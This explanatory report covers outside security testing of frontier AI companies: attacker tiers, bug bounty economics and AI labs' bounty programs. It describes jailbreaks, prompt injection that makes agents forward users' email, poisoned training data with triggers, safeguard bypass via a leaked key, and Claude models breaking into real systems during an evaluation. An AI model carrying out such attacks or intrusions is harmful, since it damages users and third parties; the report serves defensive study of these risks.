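# Outside security testing of high-value AI systems: bug bounties, vetted testers and red teams

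## What is being protected, and what does an outside security audit involve?

Outside security testing means letting people who do not work for an organization look for flaws in its systems, on agreed terms, before an attacker exploits them. Banks, software makers and armed forces have done it for decades. Companies that build advanced AI now ask outsiders to examine both the behavior of their AI models and the ordinary computers, accounts and software the companies run on. People often call all of this work an "audit," but strictly an audit is one method among several. The choice of method matters a good deal for a high-value AI system, meaning one whose theft or subversion would do serious harm. Such a system includes the model and the computers, data and people around it.

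### What an attacker would want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers of a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, noted that a thief would avoid the expense of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would need only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also escape the owner's safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

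Training methods are also worth stealing because a copied method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while a copied set of weights provides only one model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to benefit directly from a stolen method, but one without them could sell it. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because weights fill terabytes and can be kept on a few locked-down servers, while a good idea may be short enough to give away in casual conversation.

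Rivals can copy some of a model's ability without breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests, and said the practice made development much faster and cheaper.

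Companies also hold models that no customer has seen. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has a stronger model that it does not plan to release, and it routinely trains such exploratory versions. Anyone who stole one would gain abilities that outside defenders had never been able to study, and the model's safeguards might be unfinished.

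Attackers can use stolen user data for fraud, blackmail and espionage. Ladish recalls the theft of 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including security-clearance forms that ask about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. Chat logs and uploaded documents can be just as revealing. RAND's study covers only the theft of model weights, so a company could follow it closely and still have its customers' conversations stolen.

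Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful work. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what its safeguards are meant to stop, so an attacker who has one can misuse the model without stealing anything. Attackers already seek such help. Anthropic (2026) reported that over six months it disrupted a series of cyber operations in which suspected state groups, criminals and political actors had used Claude.

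The last asset is the build and deployment pipeline, which includes the training data, code repositories, outside software libraries and servers that a company uses to make a model and deliver it to customers. An intruder there can reach most of the other assets and can also tamper with the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an adversary could poison training data so that the finished model reveals secrets when triggered. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. According to Ladish, Chinese attackers took plans for the American F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure of its many contractors.

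### Five levels of attacker

How much protection these assets need depends on who might attack them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defined a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and those below it.

| Level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget per operation |
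|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have fewer resources but start with access) | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
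| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

A test that suits one row can tell a company very little about the next. The typical bounty hunter, an outsider who reports vulnerabilities for a reward, looks much like the SL2 attacker, one skilled person with some weeks and no inside access. RAND introduces bug bounties and outside reviews at SL2, adds elite outside red teams at SL3, and asks for experience with intelligence agencies at SL4. It lists 38 routes to the weights, including unpatched software, bribery, wiretaps and armed break-in. Eight of those routes look infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A bounty will not uncover these eight, since no company authorizes outsiders to bribe its staff or tap its cables. Strength on one route also doesn't make up for weakness on another,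 so a company with excellent software can still lose its weights through a forgotten second copy.

The scale is less certain at its upper levels. RAND built it from interviews with 32 experts and published sources, and the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgments about attackers who rarely get caught.

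On December 5, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments place both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or below. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, attributes the rating to two people who know the results. Unnamed sources alone would be weak evidence, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and thinks neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic conceded in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. In February 2024, Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. If both estimates are sound, the leading companies have improved by at most one level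 in nearly three years.

AI companies are recruiting from the intelligence services because they now worry about state attackers, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. According to Mehta, Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Both would slow research, which partly explains why companies have not simply adopted them.

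### Flaws in infrastructure and flaws in models

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent. In infrastructure, it may be a programming error, a wrong setting or an exposed password. Engineers can usually find the cause, fix it and confirm that the same attack now fails, but the fix helps only where someone installs it. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer that had had a patch for more than two years.

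Flaws in a model's behavior can rarely be fixed as completely as flaws in a server. The behavior arises from billions of learned numbers, so there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. Developers can train the model further or add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. These steps make failures rarer, often much rarer, but seldom rule them out. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who uses a script to make ten thousand attempts will succeed about ten times. Testers of safeguards therefore need to report how often an attack works and how much effort it took.

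In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, but a company that receives a report does not pass it on by default. The finder has to notify each affected developer separately. The study's definition of "flaw" includes any behavior that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety or security, whether or not anyone meant harm. Much of what outsiders find in models would not count as a vulnerability to a traditional security team.

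Flaws in a model's behavior and flaws in its infrastructure can combine. Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document turn an AI system against its user or owner, exploits the model's behavior, but it may damage the infrastructure if the model can run code or open files. An infrastructure flaw can also let people bypass a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without permission. For about two weeks, the model they could reach was running without the classifiers that block biological misuse. They took no weights or customer data.

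### Four methods of testing

Companies can use four main methods to test for either kind of flaw. The methods differ in who takes part, what the testers can access, how payment works and who reads the findings. Contracts vary, so the table shows the usual arrangement.

| Method | Who may take part | Access | Payment | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Anyone; in a private bounty, only invited or accepted testers | Usually what a customer has, within a published scope (the systems and flaws that count) | A reward for each valid report | The company first; sometimes the public, after a fix |
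| Penetration test | A hired firm | A defined set of systems for a limited time, sometimes with login details | A fee for the work, whatever it finds | The client |
| Red team | A small hired or in-house group | Whatever the imagined adversary might have, from nothing at all to source code | A fee or salary | A few people at the client |
| Security audit | Assessors from outside the teams they examine | Records, settings, staff interviews, sometimes the systems themselves | A fee, commonly from the company under audit | The company, and often customers or regulators in summary |

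Penetration tests and red teams are easy to confuse because both involve hired people breaking in. Penetration testers work through an agreed list of systems and try to find as many weaknesses as time allows. A red team starts from a goal, such as copying the weights, and takes any permitted route to it. The exercise also tests whether the defenders notice.

Auditors check whether a company does what it says it does. If the company states that only forty people can read the weights, the auditor checks that number against the access records. This catches neglect and false claims that an attacker might never run into. But a company that faithfully follows a weak standard can still pass, so an audit does not replace an attempt to break in.

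*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of AI companies that go further than most outside checks do today. Independent assessors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep but secure access to non-public information. The paper grades the confidence such audits can give on four assurance levels. The lowest involves limited access and, as Fortune (2026) noted, resembles the outside evaluations that AI companies already undergo, so much current testing belongs at that level even when the testers are highly skilled.

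### From insiders to independents

Testers also differ in how close they are to the company. Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* places them on a spectrum. First-party testers are the company's own staff, who have the deepest access and know the system best. Second-party testers work with the company under a contract or agreement. Longpre's examples are OpenAI's red-teaming network and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Third-party testers are everyone else, including academics, journalists, independent hackers and ordinary users. They usually have only public access, but they have no obligations to the company, and they include doctors, lawyers and speakers of languages that no internal team covers.

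The labels are not settled. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses "third-party" for assessments that its member companies arrange themselves, many of which Longpre would call second-party. So when a company says third parties have tested its model, readers still don't know who chose them or what they were allowed to see. The Forum and Longpre disagree less on substance, since the Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal work without replacing it, and Longpre also wants all three groups.

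More testers and deeper access make testing more productive, but they also increase insider risk, which is the danger that someone with authorized access misuses it or that someone else uses that person to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% for 20 people, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The number of flaws found grows more slowly than the number of testers, because later testers increasingly rediscover what earlier ones have reported.

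RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure the weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better engineering can narrow this disagreement by letting people work with the weights through a restricted software interface that makes copying them difficult.

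Honest testers can also do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had run the models without their cyber safeguards to measure what they could do, and a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment left them connected to the internet.

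## How does a bug bounty work, and what does paying more buy?

Bug bounty programs record each payment, so economists can measure what the payments buy. Nearly all of their data is about flaws in ordinary software, such as websites and browsers, and predates AI bug-hunting tools. It is therefore a better guide to bounties for an AI company's infrastructure than for its models' safeguards. Even for infrastructure, prices and speeds may have changed.

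### From report to fix

Google paid 632 outside researchers from 68 countries in 2023. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Google's rules, which set out the steps a report goes through.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a Google web application lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The researcher first checks that the bounty covers the application and looks up the reward. Google sorts its applications into tiers by how much harm a break-in could do. Under its July 2024 reward table, such a flaw earned up to $20,000 in the most sensitive applications, $10,000 in ordinary ones and $200 in some low-priority ones.

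The researcher then submits a description of the flaw, its likely impact and the steps that reproduce it. A Google security engineer triages the report by deciding whether it describes a security flaw, reproducing the flaw and judging what an attacker could do with it, which can take a couple of weeks. If the report is valid, the engineer files a bug with the team that owns the product, and a panel sets the reward, usually within another two or three weeks. The panel may pay more or less depending on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. It can still reject the claim because the flaw is out of scope, the product works as intended or someone else reported it first.

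Repairs follow a separate timetable from payment. The product team writes a fix, a security engineer verifies it, and the researcher may test it again. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found a median time to resolution of 52 days for programs on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. A flaw can therefore stay open for weeks after the researcher is paid.

Most reports to Google never lead to a product bug, but someone still has to read them. Many companies hand that work to platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) explains that the company then chooses the scope and the reward amounts, while the platform sets the rules on who may take part. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programs engage 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. They also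 cite an estimate that the average public program costs $85,000 a year, less than two software engineers cost in the UK. That figure excludes platform fees and the staff time spent on triage.

### Why one researcher finds only so much

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programs had paid by early 2016. They found that each researcher discovers only a limited number of bugs in any one program. They explain this with an older theory of software testing, in which each tester's skills and habits make them likely to find some flaws and miss others. Once testers have tried what they know, they find it much harder to discover more, even if a newcomer with a different background would quickly spot the next flaw.

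Finds are spread very unevenly among researchers. The share of researchers who find more than *x* bugs in a program falls roughly as *x* to the power −1.63, so researchers with more than 20 finds are about a third as common as those with more than ten. There is also a ceiling, which the paper puts at about 40 finds in the text but about 400 in a caption.

Money pushes researchers in the same direction. Later bugs in a program tend to pay better, but the chance of finding them falls faster than the pay rises. Maillart and colleagues estimate that within one program the expected payoff shrinks as *k* to the power −0.45, where *k* is the number of the find, so the tenth find has about 35% of the expected payoff of the first. Across all programs, the expected payoff grows slowly, as *k* to the power 0.19. These estimates don't account for the researcher's time, but they suggest why a sensible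 bounty hunter takes the easier bugs in one program and then moves to another.

If each person can contribute only a limited amount, a program needs many people. Maillart and colleagues compared different programs and found that the total number of bugs found grows as the number of enrolled researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers has about 2.14 times as many finds. But a company with popular, sprawling products will attract more researchers and also have more bugs for them to find, so the exponent does not show that one company could more than double its finds by doubling its own crowd.

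### When several people find the same bug

Evidence from Bugcrowd suggests that extra researchers bring smaller returns when the amount of software under test stays about the same. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. In spring 2020, the pandemic left many researchers with time to spare, while the number of programs grew only a little. Valid reports surged, but most of the increase was duplicates, which are correct reports of flaws someone else had already reported.

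Duplicate reports usually earn nothing. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, the researchers report that 48–49% of valid submissions earned a payment in 2017 and 2018. The share fell to 36–37% in 2019 and 16% in 2020, then returned to 36–37% in 2021. At those rates, a valid submission for a $1,000 bounty was worth about $365 on average in 2019 and $160 in 2020. The researchers think companies missed an opportunity in 2020, because the same people could have found more distinct flaws with more software to examine.

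Other counts of duplicates are lower. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that put them at 30–40% of submissions. Duplicates made up about 15% of valid reports in the Chromium browser project and about 21% in the Firefox project. These figures cover different groups of testers and count different things, so no single rate applies to every bounty.

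Duplicate reports are still useful to the company. If three strangers find the same flaw within a week, an attacker could probably find it too, so the company should fix it sooner. But the second and third finders go unpaid. A private bounty admits fewer competitors, which improves each researcher's odds of being first and is one reason top researchers value invitations.

### Why finds slow down over time

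Most programs start with a burst of discoveries. Maillart and colleagues found that weekly discoveries then fall roughly as *t* to the power −0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. The rate falls because the first researchers to arrive take the easy bugs, individual researchers run out of bugs they know how to find, and newly launched programs draw researchers away.

The last of these causes is the least certain. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programs received fewer reports in months when more new ones opened. Sridhar and Ng objected that cause and effect could be hard to separate, since a run of successful reports might persuade other companies to launch bounties. Their own data included private programs, and they used news of data breaches to isolate the effect of new launches. They found no significant drop in reports to existing programs. They did confirm that reports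 slow as programs age. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, and the median program received only four.

The rate of decline gives a simple estimate of how much a longer program adds. If weekly finds fall as *t*^−0.4, the running total grows as *t*^0.6. Doubling a program's length multiplies the total by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so the second period adds about 52% of what the first produced. In a year-long program, the first 4 weeks yield (4/52)^0.6, or about 21% of the finds, compared with 8% at a constant rate. The second half of the year yields about 34%.

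This curve is an average, and some programs depart from it. Twitter's program produced bugs at a nearly constant rate, and the one run by the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. For a typical program, though, a quiet month is weak evidence that the software is safe, since researchers may have stopped looking. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to keep recruiting new people instead of concentrating on past top performers. They also suggest publicizing major software updates, which can set off another burst of bug reports because they contain code that no outsider has tested.

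### What Google got for tripling its top reward

A company can also try to revive interest by paying more. Economists measure the response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. At an elasticity of 1, a 50% higher reward brings 50% more bugs.

Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program, using more than 3,800 monthly observations from 2014 to 2020. At that rate, a program that receives four valid reports a month could double its bounties and get less than one extra report a month. Many researchers seem to work for experience, reputation or the public good, so companies that can't pay much can still attract reports. But the estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because their data did not separate serious flaws from trivial ones. HackerOne staff also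 told them that the best researchers care more about price than beginners, who care little about it.

Google's data separates the two. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty, which had barely changed since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important targets stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, working at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months starting that July. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. They excluded bugs from special grants and live events because Google often aims these at its best researchers.

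Two other Google programs served as comparisons, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software. Their posted rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. They received 367 bugs from 199 researchers, and few people moved between them and the main program.

The study uses three overlapping measures of a valuable bug. "Tier 0" targets are systems where a break-in would have global impact. Severity is how much damage the attack could do. "High merit" reports are those of exceptional quality. The Tier 0 counts in the table are estimates calculated from the published shares.

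| Kind of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0, the most critical targets | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall elasticity of 0.21 is close to what Sridhar and Ng found, but the response was strong for the most critical targets. The Tier 0 estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 32, because it is based on only about six bugs in the 18 months before the raise and about 20 in the six months after. For high-merit reports, the interval extends well below 1, so the data don't show whether finds grew faster or slower than payments.

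Experienced researchers produced much of the gain in valuable bugs, apparently by switching to harder targets. The number of newcomers each month did not change much, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these may have come from other companies' bounties. If so, part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense, and the effect would be smaller if every company raised its rewards.

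The raise may not explain the whole increase. The average payment in the comparison programs also rose by 76%, although their posted rewards had not changed, so something else was affecting either the bugs or how Google priced them. The increase in total finds disappears without the bugs in Google's cloud products, although the increase in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remains. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump at the time of the raise and found a statistically significant one for Tier 0 bugs, but not for high-merit or high-severity bugs. A real effect might not appear as a jump, since a hard bug can take months to find. The number of bugs available to find may also have changed.

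Discoveries of the most valuable bugs (Tier 0 and high-merit) tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. The later figures are hard to interpret because AI tools were spreading by then and other companies had raised their rewards.

### The price of one more serious bug

We estimate that Google paid roughly $17,100 for each extra bug of high or critical severity it received after the raise. Wang and colleagues do not calculate this figure, so we derived it from their averages. Before the raise, Google received 9.88 of these bugs a month and paid an average of $2,291.80 for each, or about $22,600 a month. Afterwards it received 15.33 a month and paid an average of $7,558.48, or about $115,900 a month. The additional $93,200 or so bought 5.45 more bugs a month.

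That is more than twice the average payment because Google also paid the higher rate for the ten or so bugs a month it was already getting, which took up about 56% of the extra spending. The $17,100 figure assumes that the raise caused the entire increase. If it caused only half, each additional bug cost about $32,000. Neither figure includes the cost of triage or repairs.

Even $32,000 is tiny compared with the tens of millions of dollars a leading AI model can cost to train. But most bugs never lead to a theft, so whether the money is well spent depends on which flaws attackers would have found and used.

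### Do bounty hunters find what attackers would?

Oyama and colleagues build on an economic model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. A higher bounty makes researchers search harder, so they more often find a flaw before attackers do. The benefit is smaller if the two groups are looking for different flaws.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, tested this with 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium (2008 to 2022), the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox (2012 to 2022). Nobody can observe most attackers, so as a substitute, the researchers measured how often a second person independently reported a flaw that someone had already found.

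In the versions that ordinary people use, 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws were rediscovered. These rates are too high to support the argument, made by some security researchers, that hunting for bugs is nearly pointless because an attacker would probably never discover the same ones and a patch may even reveal them. The rates are still low enough that many rewards probably go to flaws that no attacker would have used.

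Rediscoveries of a flaw cluster in the first days after it is first reported, then continue at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that easy bugs are limited in number, while others may stay hidden for years. A bounty is good at finding the easy bugs but gives much less assurance about the rest, which a patient, well-funded attacker has time to look for.

External reports to the browser makers differed significantly from internal ones in the type of flaw, the part of the browser and the severity. In Chromium, the most common flaw in internal reports was a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, while in external reports it was the use of a pointer to memory that the program had already released. These differences suggest that a company could not get the same results by moving the bounty money to its own security team, though the study did not test that directly.

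Bug bounties look less reassuring when outsiders' reports are compared with real attacks. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected versions in general use, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. Attackers most often exploited a part of Firefox that bounty hunters seldom reported on. The two groups did find some of the same kinds of programming error, and memory errors were common in both sets of flaws.

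These percentages are rough because so few attacks are known. They also leave out undetected attacks, and the best attackers are presumably the hardest to detect. Still, the percentages support paying more for flaws that resemble the ones attackers use, instead of setting rewards by severity alone. For example, an AI company could offer its highest rewards for flaws on a plausible route to the model weights.

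The race model also helps show the drawback of making a bounty harder to enter. Platforms have introduced deposits, report limits and demands for a working demonstration, partly in response to floods of automated reports. These rules burden researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In one set of calculations by Oyama and colleagues, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. A company that kept its bounty amounts fixed benefited only if its savings on triage outweighed the added damage from attacks. The more a breach would cost, the larger those savings had to be, so companies with the most to lose should be the most careful about driving researchers away.

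### The rival buyers

A researcher who finds a serious flaw may be able to sell it to an exploit broker instead of reporting it for a bounty. These brokers buy previously unknown flaws, or working attacks built from them, and resell them without telling the software's maker. According to the news site ForkLog, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without a click and leaves no trace, and up to $5 million for one on Android. Google's record bounty was $605,000, for a chain of five Android flaws in 2022, which is about an eighth of Crowdfense's top Android price. ForkLog puts Google's total bounty payments for 2025 at about $17 million. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* lists a $30 million budget for Crowdfense's buying program.

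Some offers go higher. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reports that in September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for attacks on iPhones and Android phones, and said its end customer was a country outside NATO. These offers are advertised maximums, not records of sales. Published price lists can also understate the market. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive suggested that rival brokers were paying more than they listed.

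Brokers and bounty programs usually pay for different things. SecurityWeek notes that the highest prices go to chains of flaws that work remotely and need no action from the victim, because a single flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone. A bounty hunter can earn a reward by clearly reporting one flaw. A broker's client also wants an attack that works reliably and nobody else knows about. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that higher bounties make honest disclosure more attractive but do not remove the value of stealth, exclusivity and good timing.

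An AI company is therefore unlikely to win a bidding war for the most powerful attacks. In RAND's classification, leading state services can spend up to $10 million on a standard operation, enough to buy the advertised iPhone attack. But in older price lists from a Chinese exploit-buying project, Trend Micro found much lower prices for flaws in edge devices, which connect an organization's network to the internet, than for attacks on phones and computers. A bounty has a better chance of competing with brokers for these flaws, which matter because edge devices guard the systems around the weights.

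There is little evidence on how many researchers choose the other buyer. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in their general comparison group. This could be because some finders preferred to sell flaws that lead to bank accounts, or because banks had better defenses. Sridhar and Ng treat the estimate cautiously.

*The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne's summary of modeling work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, reports that price alone does not control the market for unknown flaws. The modeling found that bounties sped up discovery, especially in less mature software, but that rewarding people for building better bug-finding tools was a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stockpiles of flaws. This conclusion is notable because HackerOne makes its money from bounties.

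## What do AI companies' bounties and contests cover, and what have they found?

AI companies usually run separate bounties for flaws in their infrastructure and flaws in their models' safeguards. The infrastructure bounties resemble Google's main program and are open to almost anyone. The safeguard bounties mostly pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and the companies choose who takes part. Some newer programs fall in between and pay for ways to turn an AI agent against its own user. An agent is a model that can act, for example by browsing the web or sending email.

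### What each program pays for

| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Who may enter | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in infrastructure and products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Model content with no direct security effect |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone | Jailbreaks |
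| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Everything else |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No maximum in the program rules | Anyone outside sanctioned countries | Jailbreaks, insiders, social engineering, physical intrusion |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed biological information | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Infrastructure flaws |
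| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by an AI product, data leaks, theft of model parameters | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Flaws in more than 40 models from 14 developers | $15,000, for disclosure of weights | Anyone | Varies by model |

OpenAI has raised its security rewards twice since it launched the bounty in April 2023. The first increase, described in OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. The second kept that maximum and raised the ordinary rewards below it. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000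 before bonuses for an exceptional one.

Some bonuses reward clear reports, and others reward loyalty on a five-tier scale. The research by Maillart and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the value of the loyalty bonuses, because individual researchers tend to run out of bugs they can find in any one program. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with extra money for people who test newly launched features. These campaigns fit the research better, because outsiders have not yet looked at the new code.

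Anthropic published the current rules of its security bounty in May 2026. A tester must supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI without paying. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays once when several flaws share a cause. Anthropic treats new features as less important during their first month in preview or beta, whereas OpenAI's campaigns would put more emphasis on new code at that stage.

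OpenAI's safety bounty covers harms that would not count as ordinary security flaws. OpenAI (2026) listed three main areas in its March 25 announcement: agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. SecurityWeek reports that the agents include the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to the technology journalist Tom Quinn, so reporting the most serious hijacking of a user's agent pays a quarter of the maximum for a critical flaw in ChatGPT's software.

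Google also distinguishes between a model's words and its effects. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks themselves but covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data. For example, a finder may earn thousands of dollars if hidden instructions in a web page make Google's assistant forward the user's email, but nothing if they only make it write something silly. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by the time it launched the program.

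Google's bug bounty covers theft of model parameters, also called weights, but the reward is surprisingly low. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* puts it at up to $5,000, the same as for helping a phishing attack and about 1/40,000 of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A researcher might earn more if the theft used a flaw that also fits a higher-paying category, because a single panel now awards the highest applicable amount.

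Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty program for flaws in other developers' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* puts disclosure of model weights at the top of its price list. A jailbreak of a model's safeguards earns $500 to $1,000, but 0DIN does not accept jailbreaks about illicit substances for any of the Claude models it lists. It offers $100 for extracting a model's hidden instructions but marks that category as not applicable for every model listed.

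In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and found no bounty for model flaws at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It found that Meta's bounty program covered only privacy and security.

### Hundreds of small awards, and one large find

OpenAI's security bounty quickly attracted many hackers. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported 50 accepted flaws by mid-June 2023, about two months after the launch, with an average payment of about $786. By late March 2026 the total had reached 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. These totals imply about 25 accepted flaws a month in the first two months and about 11 a month afterwards.

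That slowdown is milder than usual. If OpenAI's program had followed the average curve that Maillart and colleagues found, 50 finds in two months would have grown to only about 275 in three years. OpenAI released many products over that time and raised its top reward, so researchers had more software to examine and a stronger incentive to do so.

Most awards are small. Quinn puts the recent average at $590.95 as of March 2026, less than 1% of the advertised maximum. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told The Record in 2023 that it made sense for OpenAI to award few prizes, given its technology footprint. A company with a handful of products gives outsiders less to attack than a bank or a carmaker does. That explanation has become weaker as OpenAI has added a browser, a coding tool and other agents.

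In September 2026, researchers at the startup Hacktron AI compromised OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository, according to *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026). OpenAI paid them a $6,500 bounty. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they combined two flaws and spent less than $3,000 on the AI tools that helped them.

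Code repositories are part of the build pipeline, so this find reached well beyond the public website. It shows that a bounty can uncover a route toward the assets that matter most. But if the three researchers spent the full $3,000, the payment left them about $3,500 for their time. When OpenAI raised its rewards in November, it promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. The Hacktron award was probably about two weeks too old to qualify.

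### Anthropic's trials of its safeguards

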